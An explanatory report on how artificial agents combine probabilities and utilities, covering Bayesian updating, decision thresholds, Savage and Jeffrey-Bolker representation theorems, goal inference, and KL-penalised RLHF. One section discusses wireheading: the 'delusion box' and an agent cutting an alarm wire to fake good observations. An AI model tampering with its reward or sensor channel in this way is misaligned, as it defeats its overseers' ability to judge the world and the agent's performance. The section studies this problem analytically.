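# How artificial agents combine probabilistic belief with preferences

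## Beliefs, utilities and the rule that joins them

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to needs some idea of how likely each possible outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to combine the two, gives likelihood and desirability separate numbers, called probabilities and utilities, and combines them only when the agent chooses. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call it the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence. They say its influence is reflected in several widespread beliefs, including the idea that probabilities and utilities are "orthogonal concepts", so that neither has any bearing on the other.

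Many working methods blur the line between belief and preference. An engineer may build an agent that reasons most carefully about possibilities where a mistake would do serious harm, or one that assigns higher probability to outcomes its designers want. This report uses "value-weighted inference", which is not an established term, for all methods in which preferences enter an agent's reasoning under uncertainty. The term implies neither praise nor blame, since some of these methods have a sound justification and others produce beliefs that are merely convenient. Telling them apart first requires the standard account of how beliefs and utilities combine.

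### From prior to posterior

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that if exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, an agent's credences in them should be non-negative and add up to 1. The second is that when the agent receives evidence, it should reduce to zero its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. This preserves the ratios between the remaining credences, which seems right because evidence that fits two possibilities equally well gives the agent no reason to shift credence from one to the other.

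Take a software agent in charge of a water pump. The pump has a fault 2% of the time. An alarm sounds in 90% of faults, but also in 10% of normal periods. Out of 1,000 periods one should expect 20 faults, 18 of them with an alarm, and 980 normal periods, 98 of them with an alarm. When the alarm sounds, it rules out the 884 silent periods. Of the 116 that remain, 18 are faults, so the credence in a fault becomes 18/116, or 0.155. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols, with the upright bar standing for "given":

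P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm) = (0.9 × 0.02) / 0.116 ≈ 0.155

The credence before the alarm, 0.02, is the prior, and the credence after it, 0.155, is the posterior. The posterior can be this low even though the alarm catches nine faults in ten, because faults are rare and false alarms come from the far more numerous normal periods. If the alarm had stayed silent, the posterior would have been 2/884, or about 0.002.

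### From posterior to action

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards; a loss or a cost is its negative. The numbers get their meaning from the agent's preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't affect the relative distances between the utilities.

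The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the action in that state)

According to the theory, the agent should take the action for which this sum is largest. Its best-known defence is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the theorem's four conditions: the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never form a cycle, they do not reverse abruptly when a probability changes slightly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion does not change which of the two it prefers. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*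 (2022) lists four challenges to the claim that all rational preferences meet them, based on infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

The pump agent has two actions, to shut the pump down or to keep it running, and can go wrong in two ways. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a needless shutdown, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, here a missed fault. Correct actions cost nothing. If the agent's credence in a fault is p, then shutting down costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average and running on costs p × c_FN. The two are equal when

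p × c_FN = (1 − p) × c_FP, which gives p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This p* is the decision threshold. The agent should shut the pump down if the probability is above p* and let it run if the probability is below p*.

Suppose a needless shutdown has a loss of 1 and a missed fault has a loss of 20. The agent is then indifferent between a certain needless shutdown and a 1-in-20 chance of a missed fault. The threshold for shutting down is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the posterior of 0.155 is well above it. The agent shuts the pump down, because the expected loss is 0.845 for shutting down and 3.10 for running on. If both errors have a loss of 1, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the agent leaves the pump running, because the expected loss of running on falls to 0.155 while that of shutting down is still 0.845. The agent's belief is the same in both cases, and with that belief the decision changes when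 a missed fault is 49/9, or about 5.4, times as bad as a needless shutdown.

An agent may therefore shut the pump down while giving odds of more than five to one that nothing is wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats this as the essence of decision-making with unequal losses, and gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to whether a dead donor's kidney should stay in the normal sequence of offers or be routed outside it. With a loss of 1 for wrongly keeping it in sequence and β for wrongly taking it out, the kidney stays in sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). The main results use β = 0.5, which makes the threshold two thirds.

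The costs in the formula are easy to get wrong. Elkan found an incoherent set in a well-known German credit dataset. It put the cost of refusing a loan at 0 for a customer who would have defaulted and at 1 for one who would have repaid, although refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way. Whoever drew up the table counted a forgone profit as a loss in one cell and measured the others from a different baseline. The threshold depends on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in the same state. If stopping the pump costs 1 even when it is faulty, a missed fault costs 19 more than the right action, and p* becomes 1/20, or 0.05.

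### The separation principle

The pump agent computed its posterior before it considered the costs. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani describe this as common practice in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*. The inference step computes the posterior "irrespectively of the loss", and the decision step then picks the action with the lowest expected loss under that posterior. The name "separation principle" fits the practice well, though control engineers use it for a related result about estimating a machine's state and controlling it.

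One might suspect that an agent could do better by planning its whole policy in advance with the costs in view. The pump is simple enough to check. Before it knows whether the alarm will sound, the agent has four policies to choose from, with these average costs per period when a needless shutdown costs 1:

| Policy | Missed fault costs 20 | Missed fault costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep running | 0.400 | 0.020 |
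| Always shut down | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Shut down only if the alarm sounds | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| Shut down only if it stays silent | 1.242 | 0.900 |

The policy with the lowest average loss in each column is the one the agent would have reached by updating first and then applying the threshold. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) restates the general result that a decision rule has the lowest average loss over everything that might happen if and only if it minimizes expected loss under the posterior for almost every observation, so the agent gains nothing by planning in advance.

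Separating beliefs from utilities is also practical, because an agent can use the same posterior for any number of decisions. Suppose the pump's owner announces the cost of a missed fault only after the alarm has sounded. The agent keeps its posterior of 0.155 and changes its threshold, provided that the announcement gives no information about the pump itself. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) notes that classical tests have trouble with a loss chosen after seeing the data, while Bayesian decision theory handles it "for free". *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same point about medical classifiers with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 15.5% of the cases given a probability of 0.155 turn out positive. If the relative seriousness of the two errors changes, a hospital can keep such a classifier and change only the cut-off.

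All this assumes that the agent has the exact posterior. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) states this condition explicitly, and *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) notes that separation is no longer optimal when the posterior is approximate. Exactness is a demanding requirement. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot with opinions about just 50 independent propositions. These can be true or false in 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs a credence for each.

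Real systems therefore settle for a simpler distribution close to the posterior, and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions r and s over the same possibilities z,

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) × log [ r(z) / s(z) ]

KL divergence is zero when r and s are identical and positive otherwise. Levine explains it through surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to what then happened. KL(r‖s) is the average extra surprise of an observer who believes s when the truth follows r. Suppose an alarm should raise an agent's credence in a fault from 0.02 to 0.155, but the agent ignores it and stays at 0.02. The divergence is then 0.155 × log(0.155/0.02) + 0.845 × log(0.845/0.98), about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.10, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance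 would be. The formula does not include costs, so an approximation can be close by this measure and still fall on the wrong side of a decision threshold.

Separation also assumes that the agent cannot manipulate its evidence. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device an agent may use to alter its own observations and give the illusion of maximal utility. If the box exists, an agent that works for a reward signal can use it to get the full reward of 1 in every period. Suppose the agent could earn 0.6 on average without using it. If P is the agent's credence that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P, and abstaining is worth at most 0.6 × P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/1.4, about 0.71, and an agent that explores its surroundings can become that confident.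 *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes the general problem. A human principal judges the state of the world and issues a reward, but the agent receives only d(reward), where d represents any change the agent has made to the channel between them.

The corresponding trick with the pump is to cut the alarm wire. An agent that forgot it had cut the wire would treat the silence as evidence against a fault and lower its credence in one to 0.002. An agent that took its own action into account would learn nothing from the silence and stay at 0.02. Levine's formal treatment rules out this mistake because the agent conditions on its past actions, so the exact posterior does not depend on its policy. Correct updating therefore protects an agent that cares about the pump. But if an agent's utility is a function of the alarm signal, cutting the wire is its best action,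 and better inference will not help because the problem is the choice of utility function.

### Two kinds of goal, and four ways in

An agent that cares about the pump has a practical goal, which concerns the world. An epistemic goal concerns the agent's own beliefs, such as their accuracy or certainty. The two kinds of goal often give an agent reason to do the same thing. *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a practical argument for obeying the laws of probability, using the example of someone who has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. This person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false, and so loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers who think money is the wrong sort of reason can use an epistemic argument for the same norm, which is that for any credences that break the laws of probability,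 some other set of credences is more accurate in every possible case.

With equal costs, the agent will keep the pump running whether or not the alarm sounds, because the posterior is 0.155 after an alarm and 0.002 after silence, both below the threshold of 0.5. Its practical goal therefore gives it no reason to listen for the alarm, though an agent that valued accurate beliefs for their own sake would still have a reason to listen.

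Values of either sort can enter an agent's reasoning at several points. They affect the choice through the threshold, and nobody who accepts expected utility theory objects to that. When an agent cannot compute its posterior exactly, they can affect where it tries to be accurate. They can also affect the search for evidence. *Decision Theory* reports that Bayesians agree that whether to look for more evidence is a pragmatic question, though Bayes' rule determines what to conclude from the evidence once it is in.

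The last place values can enter is the belief itself, where they are hardest to justify. The most obvious error is wishful belief, in which an agent raises a credence because it would like the proposition to be true. Caution can distort a belief just as much. Elkan describes a common method of making a classifier sensitive to costs by changing the mix of examples in its training data. A standard classifier acts at a threshold of 0.5. To make it behave as if the threshold were 1/21, the engineer keeps only one in twenty of the normal periods. A learner that counts frequencies in the thinned data will then put the probability of a fault after an alarm at 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0049), or 0.79. This is above 0.5, so it correctly shuts the pump down. But 0.79 mixes a belief with a cost, and it is wrong for every other purpose. A maintenance planner who treated it as the real probability would send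 out crews expecting 79 faults in every hundred alarms, and they would find fifteen or sixteen. Elkan recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the costs afterwards.

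## Whether choices can reveal beliefs and values separately

The maintenance planner would find out that 0.79 was wrong by counting faults. An observer who saw only when the agent shut the pump down could not find out, because the classifier trained on thinned data makes the same decisions as an agent with a credence of 0.155 that gives a missed fault 20 times the weight of a needless shutdown. Such an agent shuts the pump down when the odds of a fault multiplied by this relative weight are above 1. After an alarm the odds are 18 to 98, and 18/98 × 20 is about 3.67, so it shuts the pump down. An agent with a credence of 0.5 gets the same product if it gives a missed fault 3.67 times the weight. The thinned classifier gets it with equal weights, because a probability of 0.79 amounts to odds of about 3.67 to 1.

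Watching how an agent responds to evidence doesn't separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose a second agent has a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.02 and assigns a loss of 3.67 instead of 20 to a missed fault. An alarm raises its credence to 0.5, and silence lowers it to 0.012. Its odds times its loss are 3.67 after an alarm and about 0.045 after silence, exactly as for the first agent. Any other sensor would multiply both agents' odds by the same factor, so they would still act alike.

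The trick works with any number of states. Multiply the probability of each state s by a positive factor g(s), and divide every utility in that state by the same factor:

Σ p(s) × u(a, s) = Σ [p(s) × g(s)] × [u(a, s) / g(s)]

If we multiply each state's probability by a positive factor and divide the utilities in that state by the same factor, the expected utility of every action stays the same, so no choice changes. If the factors keep the total probability at 1, the result describes an expected utility maximizer with different beliefs and different values. Its utilities may be state-dependent, meaning the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses this rescaling to show that if every state matters to an agent's choices, those choices are compatible with any assignment of probabilities that gives every state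 a probability above zero.

### What Savage's postulates leave open

The statistician Leonard Savage hoped to recover both beliefs and utilities from a much richer set of choices. In his 1954 framework, an agent has preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. For example, an act might pay $100 if the pump is faulty and nothing if it is sound. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy certain postulates, they rank acts by expected utility, calculated from one probability function and one utility function. The zero and unit of the utility function are arbitrary.

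Two of the postulates, the third and the fourth, limit how much the value of an outcome can depend on the state. Under the third, an agent that prefers one outcome to another must keep that preference when it supposes any event to be true, except for events that make no difference to its choices. Under the fourth, an agent that would rather win a prize if one event happens than if another does must have the same preference whatever the prize.

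The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), using a case that Baccelli (2015) develops into four versions in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist offers him bets on the result to learn how likely he thinks it is to succeed. If she lives, x dollars are worth x to him, but the same money may have a quite different value to him if she dies.

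Suppose her death would make him cautious, so that x dollars would then be worth only √x to him, and suppose he gives the operation an even chance of success. He can bet on its failure, or on an event with a probability of 1/10 that can happen only if it succeeds. If the prize is $100, the first bet is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5 to him and the second 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. If the prize is $9, the values are 1/2 × √9 = 1.5 and 1/10 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on failure. His choice depends on the size of the prize, which breaks the fourth postulate. If her death would instead make him an ascetic who regards money as a burden, he would break the third.

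The other two husbands obey every postulate. One would be so devastated if the operation failed that no sum of money would matter to him. He would never pay a cent to bet on failure, so by Savage's method he counts as certain that the operation will succeed. The other would enjoy each dollar half as much if it failed. His credence in success is 1/2, but he bets as if it were 2/3, so Savage's method gives 2/3 as his credence.

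Savage's postulates exclude some forms of state-dependent utility, but not all. His probabilities are unique only under the convention that utility does not depend on the state, and an agent's choices cannot confirm that this convention is true of that agent. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if an agent has numerical beliefs and obeys all the postulates, there is no way to test whether Savage's probabilities are those beliefs.

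Savage replied that Aumann's case misdescribes the outcomes. Mr Smith's outcomes include his wife's fate as well as the money, so "$50 and my wife has died" and "$50 and my wife has recovered" are different outcomes and may have different utilities. Baccelli points out that this reply fits badly with the rest of Savage's theory, which requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that delivers "$50 and my wife has recovered" in the states where she dies. The reply also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, though economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

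An example with two currencies, which Baccelli adapts from earlier work by Schervish and others, shows how arbitrary the convention can be. One unit of currency B buys one unit of currency A if some event E happens, and two units if it doesn't. An agent is indifferent between winning a sum of A if E happens and winning the same sum if it doesn't. If A is assumed to have the same value in both states, the agent's credence in E must be 1/2. If B is assumed to have constant value instead, the same indifference implies a credence of 1/3, because a unit of A is worth twice as much B when E happens as when it doesn't.

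Traders in financial markets adopt a convention of this kind on purpose. Suppose a share will be worth $120 in a boom and $90 in a slump, each with a probability of 1/2, and cash earns no interest. Investors who value an extra dollar twice as much in a slump will pay (120 + 2 × 90)/3 = $100 for the share, although its average payoff is $105. Investors who were indifferent to risk would pay the same if they gave the boom a probability of 1/3. The probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 make up the risk-neutral measure, under which the price of any asset is its expected payoff, discounted if cash earns interest. An option to buy the share for $100 pays $20 in a boom and nothing in a slump, so its price should be 1/3 × 20, or about $6.67. The risk-neutral measure gives the right price for the option but understates the chance of a boom, which is still 1/2.

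### Preferences between events

Savage's method needs preferences between acts that nobody could perform. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed an alternative that avoids such gambles, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Its agent has preferences between events, which are close to preferences about which of two things to learn is true. Broome's example of an event is a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim is an average over the ways it could go. In Bolker's version of the theory, every event divides further like this, and there are no final outcomes whose value is independent of belief.

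Write P(A) for the probability of an event and V(A) for its value. If A and B cannot both happen, the value of learning that one of them has happened is

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Let Q(A) be P(A) × V(A). The top of the fraction is Q(A) + Q(B), and the bottom is P(A or B), so multiplying both sides by P(A or B) gives Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B). Probabilities of exclusive events also add. One can therefore draw each event as an arrow from the origin, with P as its horizontal coordinate and Q as its vertical one, and find the arrow for "A or B" by placing the arrows for A and B end to end. The value of an event is Q/P, the slope of its arrow, so the agent prefers events whose arrows have greater slopes.

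An agent's preferences between events partly reveal how probable it thinks they are. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is worse, and no two of them can happen together. The agent will prefer "A or C" to "B or C" exactly when it thinks A is more probable than B, because a more probable good event raises the average value further above that of C. Bolker's impartiality axiom requires this comparison to give the same result about whether two events are equally probable, whichever event serves as C.

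Preferences sometimes also show which of two events is more probable when the agent values them unequally. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers "B or C" to "A or C". If A were at least as probable as B, the agent would prefer "A or C", because A is better than B and would have at least as much weight in the average. Any probabilities that fit these preferences must therefore make B more probable than A. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and values of 3, 2 and 0, "A or C" has a value of 0.6 and "B or C" a value of about 1.11.

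### Turning belief into value

Preferences between events still leave a good deal of freedom. B is better than A whenever P(A) × Q(B) − P(B) × Q(A) is positive. Rotate the whole diagram through an angle θ, so that each event gets new coordinates:

P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ

Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ

Substituting the new coordinates into the test for "better" gives the old result multiplied by cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1. Every preference therefore stays the same, as long as all the new probabilities are positive. This operation is called Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

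A traveller at a fork does not know which of two equally likely worlds is real. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (value −1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (value 0.5) and the left path to a swamp (value −0.5). Before deciding, the traveller gives each path a probability of 1/2 in either world. The table shows the result of a 30-degree rotation. The new probabilities add up to 0.866, so P′ and Q′ have both been divided by 0.866 to make the probabilities add up to 1. This division does not change the values.

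| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

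The left path is better in both versions, but the two travellers would explain their choice very differently. The original traveller thinks the path has nothing to do with which world is real. The rotated traveller thinks that taking the left path makes Right World 75% likely (0.322/0.428), while taking the right path makes Left World 69% likely. The rotated traveller still goes left because the golden city is now worth 3.73. The difference in value between the two paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World.

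The rotation multiplies each probability by cos θ − V sin θ, which makes bad events more likely and good ones less likely. The risk-neutral measure also reweights probabilities when it gives a slump a probability of 2/3, but its factor depends on how much an extra dollar is worth in each state, while the rotation's factor depends on the value of the event itself. Events of equal value get the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. Left World and Right World both have an average value of 0 before the traveller chooses, and each keeps its probability of 1/2.

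Bolker's uniqueness theorem, as Broome states it, describes every transformation that preserves the agent's preferences. Let Q be probability P times value V. The new Q may be aQ + bP and the new P may be cQ + dP, for any constants that make ad − bc positive, keep the new P positive for every event, and keep the total probability at 1. Value then changes from V to (aV + b)/(cV + d). If c is 0, this only changes the zero and unit of value. Otherwise, the probabilities change too.

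Because probabilities must be positive, this freedom can be very small. A rotation through θ is possible only if every event has a value below cos θ / sin θ, which is 1.73 at 30 degrees. At 45 degrees the limit is 1, and the golden city would have a probability of zero. Suppose the traveller will face a hundred such forks and cares about the total. The best possible life has a value of 100, so the angle must stay below about 0.57 degrees. If the traveller expects the other forks to average out at zero, the probability of Right World given that they go left at any one fork can be at most 50.4%. If there is no limit to how good or how bad events can be, Broome shows that c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique.

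### Whether probability is partly a matter of preference

One could conclude from this that probability and utility are not separate things. If an agent's preferences fit many pairs of P and Q, nothing about P or Q makes one the belief and the other the value. Choosing a prior would then be part of choosing what to want, and the probability of a possible world might only measure how much the agent cares about what happens there. Bayesian updating seems to support this view, since an agent that learns something removes the possibilities it has ruled out from both P and Q.

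Experience can test an agent's probabilities but not its utilities. If a thousand travellers in this position go left, about 500 of them will end up in Right World, and a traveller who expected 750 will have been wrong. No count of travellers could show that a golden city is worth 1 and not 3.73. This is a good reason to think that probabilities have a distinct function, which is to predict. However, a record of outcomes shows only which credences would be accurate, and the agent's may be inaccurate. To infer the agent's beliefs from the record, an observer has to know that the agent learns from such records.

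A defender of Savage can object that the rotated traveller is not a possible agent. Savage's theory requires that the probabilities of states not depend on the agent's acts, and for the rotated traveller the path is evidence about the world. Jeffrey's theory allows this, and its critics think it should not. In a case Broome discusses, you and your twin each choose whether to act nicely or nastily. You get 5 if both are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only you are nice. If your twin is 90% likely to do whatever you do, acting nicely has a value of 4.5 in Jeffrey's theory and acting nastily a value of 1.6. But acting nastily gets you more whatever your twin does, and your choice does not affect your twin's. Broome accepts that this may be a fault in a theory of decision, but defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of which events would be good news.

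Savage's framework excludes the rotation but still allows probabilities to be rescaled state by state. Jeffrey's theory allows the rotation but generally excludes the rescaling, which would change the agent's preferences about the states themselves, such as whether it would rather learn that the pump was sound. If an observer combines the two approaches, knowing both the traveller's preferences between events and that the traveller does not regard the path as evidence about the world, then no rotation, however small, is possible in the two-path example. But the observer's knowledge of how the traveller regards the path is knowledge of a belief, and it did not come from the traveller's preferences.

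*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* assumes this kind of knowledge from the start. It uses two rankings, one of what the agent finds more likely and one of what the agent prefers, each under various suppositions. Given suitable axioms linking them, the rankings determine unique probabilities, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The paper rejects reducing the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, partly because the reduction requires implausibly strong conditions on preferences.

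In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg question whether we could learn about an agent's mind from such theorems, even if they did deliver unique numbers. They write that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it is still a machine. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, and his beliefs and utilities are then replaced with Moriarty's while his preferences stay the same. The theorem still assigns him the same numbers, but they no longer describe what he believes or wants. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* also treats representations that yield the same preferences as potentially different accounts of an agent's psychology.

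This seems to me the decisive point against treating probability as a kind of preference.

The fact that an agent's choices fit many pairs of beliefs and values does not show that the agent has no particular pair, as the argument for that view assumes. For example, one pump controller may store 0.155 for its belief and 20 for its values, and another 0.5 and 3.67. They behave alike, but an engineer who reads their memory will find different beliefs in them.

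### Inferring an agent's goals from what it does

The ambiguity matters most to an observer who wants to learn an agent's goals and use them elsewhere. Suppose an engineer watches the original pump agent, wrongly assumes that its prior for a fault is 0.1, and infers that it assigns a loss of 3.67 to a missed fault. Together, these values describe the agent's behaviour perfectly. The engineer then builds a new controller with the inferred loss and an accurate prior of 0.02. Its decision threshold is 1/4.67, or 0.214, and its credence in a fault after an alarm is 0.155, so it leaves the pump running. Under the original agent's losses, leaving the pump running has an expected loss of 3.10, against 0.845 for shutting it down.

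The engineer at least knew that the agent was maximizing expected utility. Without that assumption, the same behaviour has many more explanations. The agent might want faults to go unnoticed but always choose the action it expects to be worst by its own goals. Or it might not care about the pump and just like pressing the switch when it hears an alarm. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much, because reversing both the goal and the rule for choosing barely lengthens a description, and "it wants to do whatever it does" is shorter than any account of costs and probabilities. The observer has to assume something about how well the agent reasons and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

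People do make such mistakes. Meacham and Weisberg describe shoppers who will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One can always invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps by supposing that the shoppers especially enjoy large percentage discounts. But a utility function that fits every impulse and habit no longer describes what a person values, and a machine that adopted it as a goal would reproduce the person's errors.

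Observers can separate beliefs from values better if they have more than ordinary choices to go on. Baccelli (2015) favours a method due to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, in which agents state their preferences under stipulated probabilities. If each pump agent supposes that the chance of a fault is 10%, the agent with a cost of 20 would shut the pump down, because its threshold is 0.048, and the agent with a cost of 3.67 would keep it running, because its threshold is 0.214. The stipulated chance at which an agent changes its decision reveals its costs, and its ordinary choices then reveal its beliefs. The method would recover the credences of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It could not recover the devastated husband's credence, but it could establish that money would mean nothing to him if his wife died, so his refusal to bet on failure is no evidence that he is certain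 of success.

Nobody can observe a choice made with beliefs the agent does not have, so someone must ask the agent what it would do and trust the answer. Economists who want to rely on behaviour alone have looked instead at agents that can influence events. Such influence makes simple bets a poor guide to belief, because an archer who stands to win $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose. But how much an agent will give up to change a probability is evidence of how much it cares about the outcome. An absolute change in risk distinguishes the two pump agents better than a proportional one. If both always keep the pump running, maintenance that halves the risk of a fault is worth 0.20 to the first and about 0.18 to the second. These values are nearly the same because the second agent thinks faults five times as likely but minds each one a little less than a fifth as much. Maintenance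 that both agents know will cut the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.20 to the first and only about 0.04 to the second.

Several economists have held that behaviour can separate beliefs from utilities only when the agent has this sort of influence. Baccelli (2019) disagrees, arguing that the problem is largely peculiar to expected utility. Consider an agent that cannot settle on one probability for a fault, uses both 10% and 20%, and judges each action by the worse of the two expected utilities. Rescaling could disguise its beliefs only if one factor for "faulty" and another for "sound" kept the total probability at 1 under both estimates. Both factors would have to be 1, which changes nothing. The agent's choices can therefore reveal its beliefs more clearly than if it had settled on a single probability.

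If an agent can report its credences, an observer can also combine those reports with its choices. Researchers now do this to estimate the costs that language models act on. Access to the agent's workings allows a more direct test. If the stored cost of a missed fault is set to 3 in both controllers and the alarm sounds, each has a threshold of 0.25. The controller with a credence of 0.155 therefore leaves the pump running, and the one with a credence of 0.5 shuts it down.

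## Reweighting probabilities by utility

The pump controllers store credences and costs as separate numbers, but another common method combines the two in one distribution. This method, called exponential tilting, multiplies each possibility's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Developers in effect use it when they train language models, and economists use it to describe people who fear that their beliefs about the world are wrong. Whether tilting makes sense depends on what the probabilities describe, because becoming more likely to take a good action is different from becoming more confident of a good outcome.

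Tilting is the solution to a trade-off. Suppose an agent starts with a distribution p and can replace it with any distribution q. It wants a high average utility, E_q[U], but each unit of KL divergence from p costs it β. It therefore maximizes

E_q[U] − β × KL(q‖p)

Let q*(x) be p(x) × exp(U(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(x) = β × log Z + β × log [q*(x)/p(x)]. Putting this in place of U turns the objective into

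β × log Z − β × KL(q‖q*)

Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals q*, so the tilted distribution is the best choice. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof and notes that any other q falls short of the best by exactly the second term.

Suppose an assistant answers a question with one of three replies, which a rater scores 0, 1 and 2:

| Reply | Score | Starting probability | Tilted with β = 1 | Tilted with β = 0.5 |
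|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β at 1, the tilted distribution is worth 0.77 after the penalty, compared with 0.5 for the starting distribution. Always giving the third reply would score 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, for a net value of −0.30. Lowering β toward zero moves nearly all the probability to the third reply, while raising it keeps the distribution close to where it started.

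Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure that produces the same result without calculating Z. The assistant drafts a reply at random from its starting distribution and accepts it with probability exp((U − 2)/β), where 2 is the highest possible score. With β at 1, it accepts the first reply 14% of the times it drafts it, the second 37% of the time, and the third always. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts about 81, 110 and 100 of the three replies, and each reply's share of the accepted drafts is its tilted probability. The assistant needs 3.4 drafts on average to accept one, or 6.6 if β is 0.5. Lowering β gives better replies on average but takes more drafts, so a higher β can represent an agent with less time to think.

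### Tilting choices

The probabilities in this example describe what the assistant does, so tilting them yields a policy (a rule for how often to take each action) and leaves beliefs about the world unchanged. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) derives the same kind of policy for an agent that maximizes expected utility but can move only a limited distance, measured by KL divergence, from its default behaviour. A tighter limit corresponds to a higher β.

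A language model is also a policy, since it assigns a probability to every reply it might give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) says that few people understood the reason for the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy is to always give the highest-scoring reply, and models trained this way lose fluency and variety. This would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

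With the penalty, the ideal result is a tilted version of the original model, which Korbak and his co-authors interpret as a Bayesian update. The original model is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as the likelihood, and the trained model approximates the posterior. If developers only want to ban curse words, they can use a factor of 0 for replies that contain one and 1 for all others, which makes tilting the same as conditioning the original model on the reply having no curse words.

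On this reading, training can fail because it doesn't reach its target or because the target is wrong. Suppose the rater mistakenly gives the first reply a 2 as well. With β at 1, training raises the probability of this reply from 0.60 to 0.74. By the correct scores, the trained assistant is worth 0.31 after the penalty, down from 0.5 before training.

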